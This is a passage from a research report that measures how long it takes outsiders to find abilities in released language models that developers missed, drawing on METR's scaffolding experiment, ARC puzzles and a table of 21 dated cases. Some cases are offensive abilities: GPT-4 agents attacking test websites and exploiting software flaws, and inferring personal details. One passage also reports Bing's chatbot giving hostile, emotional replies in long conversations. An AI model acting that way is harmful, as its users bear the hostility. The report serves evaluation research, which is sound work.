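Their example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to do as well, so the gain is greater than 20. On another set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times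 its compute, so those results show only that the gain is more than seven.

The survey's main finding, a gain above five for most techniques, is therefore rough. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, could often calculate only a lower bound, and say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Gains can also vary greatly between tests. By the survey's estimates, combining training on carefully cleaned scientific data with voting among several answers was worth more than 2,000 times the compute on two mathematics tests, but only a little over six times on two broader science tests.

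Compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement but not its source. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above nine on many tests, and it only gives the model room to write out its own reasoning. Toolformer's gain was above 20, but a calculator did some of the arithmetic. Ranking techniques by this measure would therefore show a developer how far a released model might improve, but not which improvements came from abilities the model already had at release.

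### METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents

The ARC results might suggest that outsiders can always multiply a model's score with clever software. An experiment published in March 2024 points the other way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran it. (It had previously called itself ARC Evals, but it has no connection with the puzzles.)

METR used 195 tasks in 12 groups. They included programming, repairing servers, breaking into a practice computer, and answering difficult questions that required research or estimation. An agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it take repeated actions) worked on each task with a generous limit of 500,000 tokens.

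METR first kept the scaffold simple and changed the model. With GPT-4's base model, the agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, it succeeded on 30%. METR reports a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as its best scaffold gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold by adjusting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so if the two errors were independent, the real gain could be between zero and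 about 16 points. Two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

The 26-point figure may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and included some groups of tasks only after a related model had succeeded on at least one of them. The eight-point figure may be too low because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface and tried a limited selection of techniques. METR also did not focus its tasks on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI's own training might have left more room for improvement.

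Software raised GPT-4o's puzzle score much more than it raised the scores of METR's agents, probably because ARC puzzles come with answers to test against. A search can discard thousands of wrong programs before it submits anything. METR's tasks allowed one submission and gave no feedback on it, and METR left out some well-known scaffolds because they relied on several submissions. Berman says his own method works on ARC because guesses are easy to check, and that it would be hard to extend to questions where they are not. By this reasoning, large gains after release are most likely on tasks where success is obvious, and exploiting a software flaw is often such a task.

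### Sorting the cases by what somebody added

The dispute about credit may never end, but people can agree on what a method added to the released model. Each case can go into one of five classes, and a case with several additions goes into the last one that applies:

- Wording covers new instructions or a new format for the input. Data that form part of the question belong here, such as the 50 data points in a regression problem.
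- Examples are worked solutions to other problems, which show the model how to respond.
- Samples means that the method draws several answers and selects or combines them.
- Tools are software that does part of the task, such as running code, browsing or dividing up a picture.
- Training is anything that changes the weights.

The record should also give the cost, as the number of attempts per answer and the preparation needed. Here are the lags for the dated cases so far, using the earliest public showing:

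| Last addition needed | Cases | Cost | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-3: web components, commas, translation, step-by-step reasoning; text-davinci-003: analogies; GPT-4: personal details; Claude 3 Opus: regression; Llama 3.1 base: author identification; gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-3.5: chess | Usually one attempt, little preparation | Less than a day to about 19 months |
| Examples | GPT-4o: chess | One attempt per move, three examples | At most 6 months |
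| Samples | text-davinci-003: forecasting; GPT-4: medical exams; GPT-4 Code Interpreter: mathematics | 5 answers for medicine, 16 for mathematics, many for forecasting | 1 to 10 months |
| Tools | GPT-4V: finding objects; GPT-4: websites and software flaws; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: ARC puzzles | From one numbered picture to about 8,000 programs per puzzle | About 3 weeks to at most 13 months |
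| Training | None, because new weights start a new record | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Code Interpreter is in the third class because its Python tool was part of the released product. The ARC results are in the fourth class because getting them required software to run the programs the models wrote.

Readers who share Chollet's doubts can count only the first two classes, while those who agree with Greenblatt can count the first four. The choice matters less because long lags occur even with the simplest methods. The better translation prompt for GPT-3 took eight months to appear, although it needed no examples, software or extra attempts. Such cases are the best evidence that testers missed something, since nobody had to invent a technique first.

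In the tools class, running the same method with a weaker model is another useful check. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the ability probably comes mostly from the software. The website attacks pass this check easily, because GPT-3.5 failed almost completely in the same kind of scaffold. The numbered pictures also pass, but on less evidence, because the researchers tried the two weaker models on only a few examples.

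Safety arguments have to count more abilities than the record of lags does, because a working exploit is just as useful to an attacker whether the ability came from the model or the scaffold. An argument that a model can't do something therefore has to cover all the sampling and tools that a plausible attacker could afford. If the weights are public, it also has to cover training, because anyone can fine-tune a copy.

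## How long was the typical lag?

The median lag from release to the first public demonstration is about four months in the 21 dated cases. For the 18 of these that also have a measured result, the median lag to that result is about five months. Both figures are rough and exclude abilities that are still undiscovered.

### The cases

The table below orders the cases from the previous sections by their lag to the first public showing. When one paper tested several models, the table includes only one of them, so that a single experiment isn't counted more than once.

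Brockman (2023) reran Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and reported in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* that the original davinci and all its successors could score at least 60%. The method had been on "an obscure wiki" since 2020, according to the project's description, which is reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Re-Running Word in Context*. The lag to the first measured result is at most seven months if the 2020 score counts, and 32 months if only the rerun does.

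The translation case needs a correction, because *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) published scores only for two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and not for davinci. With Curie, the paper's prompt without examples scored 33.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while OpenAI's prompt with ten examples scored 27.9. With Babbage, the prompt without examples scored slightly lower than the ten-example prompt. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for a model of about Curie's size given 64 examples. The comparison is not exact, because Reynolds and McDonell got lower scores than OpenAI even when they copied its prompts. But they may have found an easier way to get a known level of skill from the model rather than a way to get more skill.

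One candidate, the ability to recognise nonsense questions, is missing because people disagree about whether GPT-3 had it. In July 2020 Lacker reported in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* that the model answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. For example, it answered that the sun has one eye. A LessWrong user later claimed that GPT-3 could often recognise such questions if the prompt instructed it to answer them with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that the model was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones.

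| Ability | Model version | Lag to first showing | Lag to first measured result | Finder (first showing) | What was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Less than a day | 4 days | Slatton | Wording |
| Analogies | text-davinci-003 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | Webb and colleagues | Wording |
| Finding objects in pictures | GPT-4V | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | Yang and colleagues | Tools |
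| Web components | davinci | 1 month | Blank | Shameem | Wording |
| Regression | Claude 3 Opus | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | Vacareanu and colleagues | Wording |
| ARC puzzles | GPT-4o | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | Greenblatt | Tools |
| Step-by-step reasoning | davinci | 1 to 2 months | 20 to 23 months | AI Dungeon players, interface users | Wording |
| Retrieval from long documents | Claude 2.1 | At most 2 months | At most 2 months | Anthropic | Wording |
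| Arithmetic with commas | davinci | At most 3 months | Blank | Early users | Wording |
| Chess | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT | At least 3.5 months | At least 3.5 months | A user | Wording |
| Personal details from posts | GPT-4, June 2023 | 4 months | 4 months | Staab and colleagues | Wording |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 1 to 5 months | 1 to 5 months | Zhou and colleagues | Samples |
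| ARC puzzles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version unconfirmed | 1.4 to 5.5 months | 1.4 to 5.5 months | Berman | Tools |
| Chess | GPT-4o | At most 6 months | At most 6 months | Dynomight | Examples |
| Word in Context | davinci | At most 7 months | 7 to 32 months | Brockman | Wording |
| French to English | Curie | 8 months | 8 months | Reynolds and McDonell | Wording |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4, version unconfirmed | At most 8 months | At most 8 months | Nori and colleagues | Samples |
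| Time-series forecasting | text-davinci-003 | 10 months | 10 months | Gruver and colleagues | Samples |
| Attacking test websites | GPT-4, version unconfirmed | At most 11 months | At most 11 months | Fang and colleagues | Tools |
| Exploiting known flaws | GPT-4, version unconfirmed | At most 13 months | At most 13 months | Fang and colleagues | Tools |
| Recognising an author | Llama 3.1 405B base | 19 months | Blank | A writer at Understanding AI | Wording |

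### The median and the spread

The calculations use the higher number wherever a lag is a range or an upper limit. For GPT-3.5's chess, where the lag has only a lower limit, they use 3.5 months. The middle half runs from the median of the shorter lags to the median of the longer ones, so about a quarter of the cases lie on each side of it.

The two most doubtful cases are French translation, because OpenAI may already have reported that level of skill, and author recognition, which depends on a single success. The table gives each figure with and without them. Only French translation drops out of the rows for measured results, because author recognition has no measured result.

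| Cases included | End of lag | Number | Median (months) | Middle half | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | First showing | 21 | 4 | 1.2 to 8 | 0 to 19 |
| All but the doubtful two | First showing | 19 | 3.5 | 1.2 to 7 | 0 to 13 |
| All | Measured result | 18 | 5.3 | 1.2 to 10 | 0.1 to 32 |
| All but the doubtful two | Measured result | 17 | 5 | 1.2 to 10.5 | 0.1 to 32 |
| No added samples or tools | First showing | 13 | 3 | 1.1 to 6.5 | 0 to 19 |
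| The same, without the doubtful two | First showing | 11 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 7 |
| No added samples or tools | Measured result | 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 to 8 | 0.1 to 32 |
| The same, without the doubtful two | Measured result | 9 | 3.5 | 1 to 14.5 | 0.1 to 32 |

Leaving out the eight cases that needed several samples or added tools shortens the median lag by a month or more, but it is still a few months. The dispute about whether a search method reveals an ability or supplies it therefore matters little for the typical lag. The difference is some evidence that elaborate methods take longer to appear, but the groups are small.

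The two stopping rules also give similar medians, mainly because 15 of the 18 cases with a measured result have the same lag under both. The long delays between a demonstration and a measured result come from step-by-step reasoning and Word in Context, both in the original GPT-3.

Uncertain dates and model versions affect the median more than either choice does. If every uncertain lag were as short as the evidence allows, the median time to the first demonstration would fall from four months to about five weeks. Four months is therefore close to the upper end of the plausible range for the median of these 21 cases.

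### Early finds and a long tail

People noticed six of the 21 abilities within six weeks of release, and nine within three months. Seven went unnoticed for more than six months, two of them for more than a year. Discoveries are most frequent just after release and become rarer over time.

These numbers fit well with a simple curve in which people find half of the remaining abilities every four months. On that curve, about seven of the 21 abilities would take more than six months to find, and two or three would take more than a year. The actual numbers are seven and two.

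The good fit proves very little, because about twenty hand-picked cases are too few to determine a curve. If they were a random sample, each would have an even chance of falling below the true median, and there would be a 97% chance that the true median lay between the sixth-shortest lag (five weeks) and the sixth-longest (eight months). The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases were hand-picked and some are closely related. A curve on which a tenth of all abilities are never found could also produce the same table, since those abilities would not appear in it.

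### Which cases are missing

The estimated lag is too long because people are more likely to remember abilities that went unnoticed for a long time than routine finds from the first weeks. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, is famous partly because researchers took so long to write about it.

A list like this can miss many early finds, as GPT-3's first month shows. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* collected demonstrations that users had posted by then, many of which generated code. Gwern's *GPT 3* mentions users who got the model to write database queries, turn text into LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics), and match emoji with plausible colour codes. Of all these finds, only Shameem's web components are in the table. If ten more qualified, each with a lag of one month, the median lag to the first showing would drop from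 four months to five weeks.

Recorded lags are also too long when a discovery was private and left no date, or was obscure and easy to overlook. Without the wiki post, the recorded lag to the first demonstration of Word in Context would be 32 months instead of at most seven. Reynolds and McDonell noted in 2021 that users had mostly shared successful prompts on blogs and social media, and that they could not feasibly compile all the relevant contributions. Developers may also know more than they publish, as OpenAI apparently did about chess.

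Abilities that are still undiscovered have the opposite effect, making the typical lag look shorter than it is. They are missing from the table, but they will have the longest lags if anyone finds them.

Suppose a released model has nine abilities that its developer missed. People find five of them after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 months, and the other four are still undiscovered after two years. The median of the five known lags is 4 months, but the median of all nine is the fifth-shortest lag, which is 12 months however long the other four take. With two more undiscovered abilities, the median would be the sixth-shortest lag, which would be known only to exceed two years.

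In the real cases, ten undiscovered abilities, each with an eventual lag of more than eight months, would raise the median lag to the first showing from four months to eight. Twenty-one or more, each hidden for longer than 19 months, would raise it above the longest lag in the table. Nobody knows how many undiscovered abilities there are, so the net direction of the bias is also unknown. They are the greater worry for a developer who relies on an inability argument, because a forgotten early find doesn't weaken the argument once testers have taken it into account.

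### What a better dataset would need

To build a better dataset, researchers would fix a list of abilities, each with a success threshold, before looking at any discovery dates. They would test for every ability on archived models whose exact weights are known, using the best current elicitation methods. For each ability they found in a model, they would search the public record for the first report. If there was none, they would record the ability as undiscovered up to the date of the test. The dataset would then include unremarkable abilities as well as striking ones, and it would show how many of the abilities found had never been reported.

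Outsiders can do this today only for models with public weights. Developers would have to preserve the others and allow tests on them.

The harder problem is the list itself, because people can only write down abilities that they have thought of. Software could help with this. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The procedure repeats these steps:

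1. The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it is not interestingly different from them.
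4. The subject attempts the surviving tasks several times with step-by-step reasoning. Consistent success goes into the archive as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to add 3 to 5, double the result and subtract 4. About 20% of the proposals were still new at the end.

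The researchers then gave all 1,330 tasks, unchanged, to Llama3-8B, a much smaller model. This is close to what an archive study would do, except that these tasks had been tailored to GPT-4o. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the scientist for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks, including many unusual combinations of subjects that GPT-4o had not proposed. Because the choice of scientist affects the list, a fixed list should draw on several. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), a model also writes new task families, using prompts that ask for a different capability or a harder variant.

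The automatic scoring is not yet accurate enough to date discoveries without human checks. In a survey, people considered 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with human verdicts at an F1 of 0.86, a measure that falls when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 0.88, because people judged 78.6% of the answers correct. The automatic scoring accepted about four fifths of the answers that people considered wrong, though Lu and colleagues describe the agreement as high and the bias towards accepting answers as slight. Some of those people may have been mistaken, especially on hard tasks, but false successes in the archive would add abilities to the dataset that the model never had.

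The experiments also covered only text tasks with a single reply, so they could not have found GPT-4's attacks on websites, which needed a browser and many steps. Llama 3.1 405B would be a useful test case for abilities that a single text reply can show. Its weights are public, and its ability to recognise an author went unreported for 19 months. The model acting as the scientist should have training data that end before the ability was reported, so that it cannot repeat a known discovery. If it never proposes a task about authorship, the automated list misses this ability, as the human lists did.

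## Who found the abilities?

Independent users were the first to show ten of the 21 abilities in public, and university researchers were first with seven. Microsoft researchers were first with two, and Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research with one each.

Independent users are people who published as private individuals, bloggers, programmers, players or journalists. A team from several institutions counts under the first author's main institution. As before, the medians use the highest possible value where a lag is a range or an upper limit.

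| Group | First showings | Median lag (months) | First measured results | Median lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent users | 10 | 4.5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Academics | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Other companies' laboratories (Microsoft) | 2 | 4.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| The developer (Anthropic) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety researchers (Greenblatt) | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The medians are not good evidence that any group was faster than another. Those for independent users and academics differ by half a month, and reclassifying one case can change that gap. For example, Reynolds and McDonell count as independent users because they published their research paper without a university affiliation. If they counted as academics, the median time to the first showing would be 3.5 months for independent users and 6.5 months for academics.

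The rule for mixed teams matters most for step-by-step reasoning. Kojima worked at the University of Tokyo and had co-authors from Google, so their measurement of davinci, 23 months after its release, counts as academic. If Wei and colleagues' January 2022 paper counts as the first measurement instead, the credit goes to Google, the academics' median falls from 7.5 months to 5, and the median for other companies' laboratories rises from 4.3 months to 8.

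The counts for developers and safety evaluators are low partly because of how the cases were chosen. If a developer finds an ability before release and reports it at launch, there is no lag, so the ability isn't counted as a case. Abilities that evaluators find under a confidentiality agreement are also left out if the developer then publishes the findings. The table shows who found the abilities that developers had missed or not reported, so it doesn't show who finds the most abilities overall.

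### What outsiders did well

Independent users mostly found abilities that needed only the right wording. Eight of their ten cases are in the wording class, compared with three of the academics' seven. Trying a strange prompt takes almost no effort, and independent users don't have to justify it to a supervisor or a reviewer. The AI Dungeon players who had fictional characters do arithmetic were playing a game, and Slatton posted his chess result on the day the model came out.

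Users also do things developers do not expect. NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that Microsoft had not expected testers of its Bing chatbot to hold conversations that lasted for hours and became personal. Long conversations brought out hostile and emotional replies. Such replies are a behaviour rather than an ability, but a developer can also miss an ability if its staff never use the model in the way that reveals it.

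Independent users are less likely to leave a measured result for the abilities they find. They found all three abilities in the table that still have none (web components, arithmetic with commas and author recognition).

Academics reported a score in all seven of their cases. Four also needed a method that takes time to build or money to run, such as repeated sampling with a vote or a scaffold for attacking websites. The personal-details study used a simple prompt, but measuring GPT-4's accuracy still took weeks of labelling.

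In all seven academic cases, the first public showing was the finished paper, so the academics' median of five months overestimates how long they took to notice the abilities. A hobbyist's post, by contrast, may appear within hours of the discovery.

Academic work can also be quick. Webb and colleagues reported their analogy results three weeks after text-davinci-003 came out, presumably because they already had the problems and the students' scores and only had to run the new model.

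### What companies could do

Google's researchers had their own large models, the computing power to run them and the staff to test a method thoroughly. A hobbyist with access only to GPT-3 could not have shown that chain-of-thought prompting also worked on another company's model, as Wei and colleagues did with PaLM. Google measured the ability and established that it was general, long after players had found it.

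Microsoft is harder to classify because it is OpenAI's partner and investor rather than its rival. Its researchers did not always have better access to the models than outsiders did. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4V, they had to submit images by hand through the same website as everyone else.

Only developers know what is in their models' training data, which gives them a good list of abilities to test for. OpenAI knew that it had trained GPT-4 on records of strong chess games, but outsiders learned this only in December 2023.

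But such knowledge doesn't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a published conversation, Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, recalled being surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. OpenAI had made no special effort to collect code, but perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text it had gathered from the web turned out to be Python. Even if they had known that figure beforehand, few people would have guessed that so little code was enough. In a memo summarising its 2022 paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Anthropic concludes, as Bowman does, that nobody can predict individual abilities ahead of time.

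### "A million people"

Amodei also made the much-quoted claim that a model's developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of its abilities.

Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes Amodei's remark without naming the news report it came from. The same passage appears in *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post article syndicated on another newspaper's website. The original appears to be *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), which The Washington Post published on 17 February 2023 with the same opening sentence. Amodei was speaking at a conference on generative AI on Tuesday, 14 February.

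Amodei's example was GPT-3. During training, OpenAI found that the model could speak Italian and write Python, neither of which the company had anticipated. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. The Washington Post doesn't name the user, but the description fits Sharif Shameem's posts of July 2020. OpenAI's public demonstrations of code completion had left it unclear whether the company already knew about this ability. If the user was Shameem, Amodei's account confirms from inside OpenAI that it didn't.

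Taken literally, the remark describes an ability that only about one user in a million would find. If each user had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would find the ability is 63% among a million users and only 0.1% among a thousand.

The website example doesn't fit those numbers. Shameem posted his demonstrations about a month after release, when OpenAI was still admitting a limited number of people to a private trial, so a small group of curious programmers was enough to find the ability. The remark is more plausible as a claim about the variety of users, because a large public includes people whose interests the developer's staff don't share.

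Amodei added that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later, and within a year Fang and colleagues had published their results on hacking websites. In that case, finding the ability depended less on a large public than on a few specialists who built a scaffold and a set of test sites.

### How access decided who could look

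Independent users were the first to show each of the five abilities found in the GPT-3 models of 2020, but only five of the 16 cases from later models. Access partly explains the change. OpenAI chose whom to admit to GPT-3's private trial, and it turned down Marcus and Davis, who were established researchers. Anyone could use a fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, however, by paying to play AI Dungeon. Once OpenAI had opened its interface and ChatGPT to the public, university groups could test a new model within days, and they became the largest group of finders.

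Some methods of finding abilities cost more than others. Acher tested chess on a budget of $100, while the ARC leaderboard allowed $10,000 in model fees. People with an employer, a grant or a prize to cover the fees have an advantage when a method needs thousands of attempts per question, but not when it only needs a new wording.

Finding an ability also depends on the type of interface. Chess and author recognition both showed up most readily when a model continued a text, and the public could never use GPT-4's base model this way. OpenAI has also withdrawn davinci and its successors, so the public can no longer look for undiscovered abilities in them. Only OpenAI could still do so, if it kept the weights.

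Public weights remove that problem, because a copy can't be withdrawn. They also allow methods that a chat window doesn't, such as reading a model's internal activations. Yet only one of the 21 cases, Llama 3.1 405B, involves a model with public weights. One reason is that 17 of the cases come from OpenAI's models, which had the most users and attention. Another is that the Llama model is hard to run. Its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most people have to rent hardware or find a company that hosts the base model.

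### How dated are the models that academics test?

The table includes academics only if they found something new, so they aren't a typical group. Two large audits show which models academics in general test.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. They used a language model to sort 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or other applied fields. They then compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, with GPT-5 set at 150. For each paper, they calculated how far the best model it tested scored below the best model publicly available when the tests took place.

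The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six had no gap. The median was lowest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and highest in education, at 12.63. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when the tests took place. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If they assume no delay between testing and publication, the median gap rises to 14.84 points, and if they assume a year, it falls to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a date, the median is 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers state the date far more often than researchers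 who test coding. There is strong evidence that academics usually test models behind the best available, but much weaker evidence of how far behind those models are.

The other audit covers medicine and measures the delay in time. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For the 5,775 records that named a model with a known release date, it measured the time from the release of the newest such model to the study's publication. The mean delay rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

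Some increase was inevitable, because models age once their developers stop updating them. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean age would have reached 10.92 quarters. They offset about 56% of that increase by moving to newer models.

Randomised trials, which give the strongest medical evidence, tested models with a median age of seven quarters. For preprints, which appear before peer review, the median was one quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of the preprints, and that the age difference disappeared among studies of families still in development.

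That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A trial that began in 2023 may have used a model that was current then but whose family the developer had abandoned by the time the trial was published, so a slow trial can end up with a "discontinued" model. For families still in development, the audit assigned each study the latest release available at publication, even if the researchers had used a much older one, which would hide the effect of a slow trial. The comparison also included only 22 randomised trials.

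Both audits report how old the tested models were, whether or not the researchers found anything new, so neither measures a discovery lag. Suppose a group published another test of Heron's crossword skills in March 2024. The model would be 24 months old, but the discovery lag would still be two months, because a user had posted solved clues in May 2022. An average model age of eighteen months therefore doesn't mean that abilities go unnoticed for that long.

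The audits help explain who finds abilities, because researchers who test older models are unlikely to be the first to notice a new model's abilities. They can also spread outdated impressions of what AI can't do. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

### Who gets the credit

Journals and preprint servers give a paper a date and a permanent address, and other researchers cite it. A forum post is more easily lost, and even people who read it may not recognize that it shows a new ability.

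Microsoft's Bing chatbot illustrates this, though it again concerns a behaviour rather than an ability. In February 2023, after a disturbing conversation between the chatbot and a journalist, Microsoft's chief technology officer said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). But a user had already described similar problems on Microsoft's own website. Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, dates the post to 23 November 2022 and says it came from a user in India with access to an unannounced preview. According to a later Fortune report (2023), Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic drew attention to the post only in February, and remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered the user had no idea what was going on. Without Schmidt, the record would probably credit journalists with the discovery and date it about three months too late.

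Similar losses almost certainly bias the counts towards academics. If the ten extra GPT-3 demonstrations imagined earlier were added to the table, each with a lag of one month, independent users would account for 20 of the 31 cases. Their median lag would fall from 4.5 months to one month, while the academics' median would stay at five.

Gwern's well-kept archive, by contrast, raises the count for independent users. It documents four of the five GPT-3 cases from 2020, and it records that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, rediscovered step-by-step prompting before academic groups did. If those four early finds had not been recorded, independent users would have only six cases, and academics would be the largest group with at least seven. The credit for step-by-step reasoning would go to the researchers who measured it in 2022.

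## Did the lags shrink as more people tested the models?

The median lag from a model's release to the first measured result fell from 23 months for the GPT-3 models of 2020 to about three and a half months for models released in 2024. Over the same period, the median lag to the first public showing rose slightly, from three months to five and a half. The table groups the 21 cases by the year of the model's release and again uses the highest possible value wherever a lag is uncertain.

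| Release year | Cases | Median lag to first showing (months) | Cases with a measured result | Median lag to measured result (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 3.4 |

The groups are so small that one case can move a median by months. The 23-month median comes from only three cases, and it drops to eight months if Brockman's 2020 score counts as the first measured result for Word in Context. Even a table with hundreds of cases could mislead, because people have had more time to find abilities in the older models.

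### How a short search makes lags look short

A lag can be recorded only after someone finds the ability. If the search for cases ends six months after a model's release, every recorded lag for that model will be under six months, even if its other abilities stay unnoticed for much longer. This bias, called right truncation, makes it look as if people found the newest models' abilities fastest.

In the 2024 row, for example, the median lag to the first showing is 5.5 months. It would have been 3.4 months if the search had ended in December 2024, because nobody had yet reported that Llama 3.1 could recognise an author.

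An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the lags of all abilities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months, in every release year. (In an exponential distribution, the chance that somebody finds a hidden ability in the next month stays the same however long it has been hidden.) The search ends in December 2024. For a model released *T* months before that, with a true mean lag of *μ*, the mean of the lags on record is

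*μ* − *T* / (e^(*T*/*μ*) − 1)

The formula sums the lags up to *T*, each weighted by its probability, and divides by the share of abilities found by then, 1 − e^(−*T*/*μ*). For a model released in March 2023, *T* is 21 months and *T*/*μ* is 0.875. The term subtracted from *μ* is 21/1.40, or 15.0, so the mean lag is 9.0 months.

| Release | Months of follow-up | Share of abilities found | Mean lag on record (months) |
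|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 54 | 89% | 17.6 |
| March 2023 | 21 | 58% | 9.0 |
| June 2024 | 6 | 22% | 2.9 |

In the last column, people appear to have become six times as fast at finding abilities, though their speed has not changed. When the follow-up is short, the recorded mean is close to half the length of the follow-up whatever the true mean is, so it contains almost no information about the true mean. If the true mean were 240 months instead of 24, the recorded mean for a six-month follow-up would rise only from 2.88 to 2.99 months.

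#### Equal follow-up

The simplest remedy is to compare models over the same number of months after each one's release. In the example, a 24-month limit would mean waiting until all three models had been out for two years, then counting only the abilities found in each model's first 24 months. All three would then have a mean lag of 10.0 months, with 63% of their abilities found. By December 2026, this comparison is possible for every model released up to December 2024.

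Applying the limit to the 21 real cases does not change the column for first showings, because the longest lag there is 19 months. In the column for measured results, it removes the rerun of Word in Context, which had a lag of 32 months. That leaves two cases for 2020, French translation and step-by-step reasoning, with a median lag of 15.5 months. Measured lags still fall after this correction, but there is very little evidence for the trend.

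A calendar window also overstates how long people could test some models. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 about 13 months after releasing it, so outsiders could hardly have found a new ability in it 20 months after release. A careful comparison would count only the months each model was available.

#### The same bias in AIDS research

Epidemiologists faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to estimate how long HIV infection takes to become AIDS. They could date the infection for patients infected by a blood transfusion, but they learned of these patients only after they were diagnosed with AIDS. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, pointed out that the observation period might be too short to capture long incubations. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data,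 with Application to AIDS*, treated the process in reverse time, working back from the longest lags to the shortest. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, analysed transfusion cases reported to the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and obtained simple estimates without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. They also showed that such data cannot determine the total number of infected people or the percentiles of the incubation period, because nobody knows how many infected people have yet to fall ill.

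The reverse-time idea is easy to try on the invented models. Give each of them 100 abilities, so that people have found 89, 58 and 22. In each model, 22 of the finds came within six months. Pooling everything would put 66 of the 169 lags, or 39%, under six months. The correction proceeds in two steps:

1. Only the 2020 model had 54 months of follow-up. Of its 89 finds, 58 came within 21 months, which is 65%.
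2. The 2020 and 2023 models both had at least 21 months. Of their 116 finds within 21 months, 44 came within six, which is 38%.

Multiplying the two shares gives 25%, which is the correct share among abilities found within 54 months. The calculation doesn't cover abilities that take longer to find. The 2024 model adds no information to this estimate, because all its recorded lags had to be under six months.

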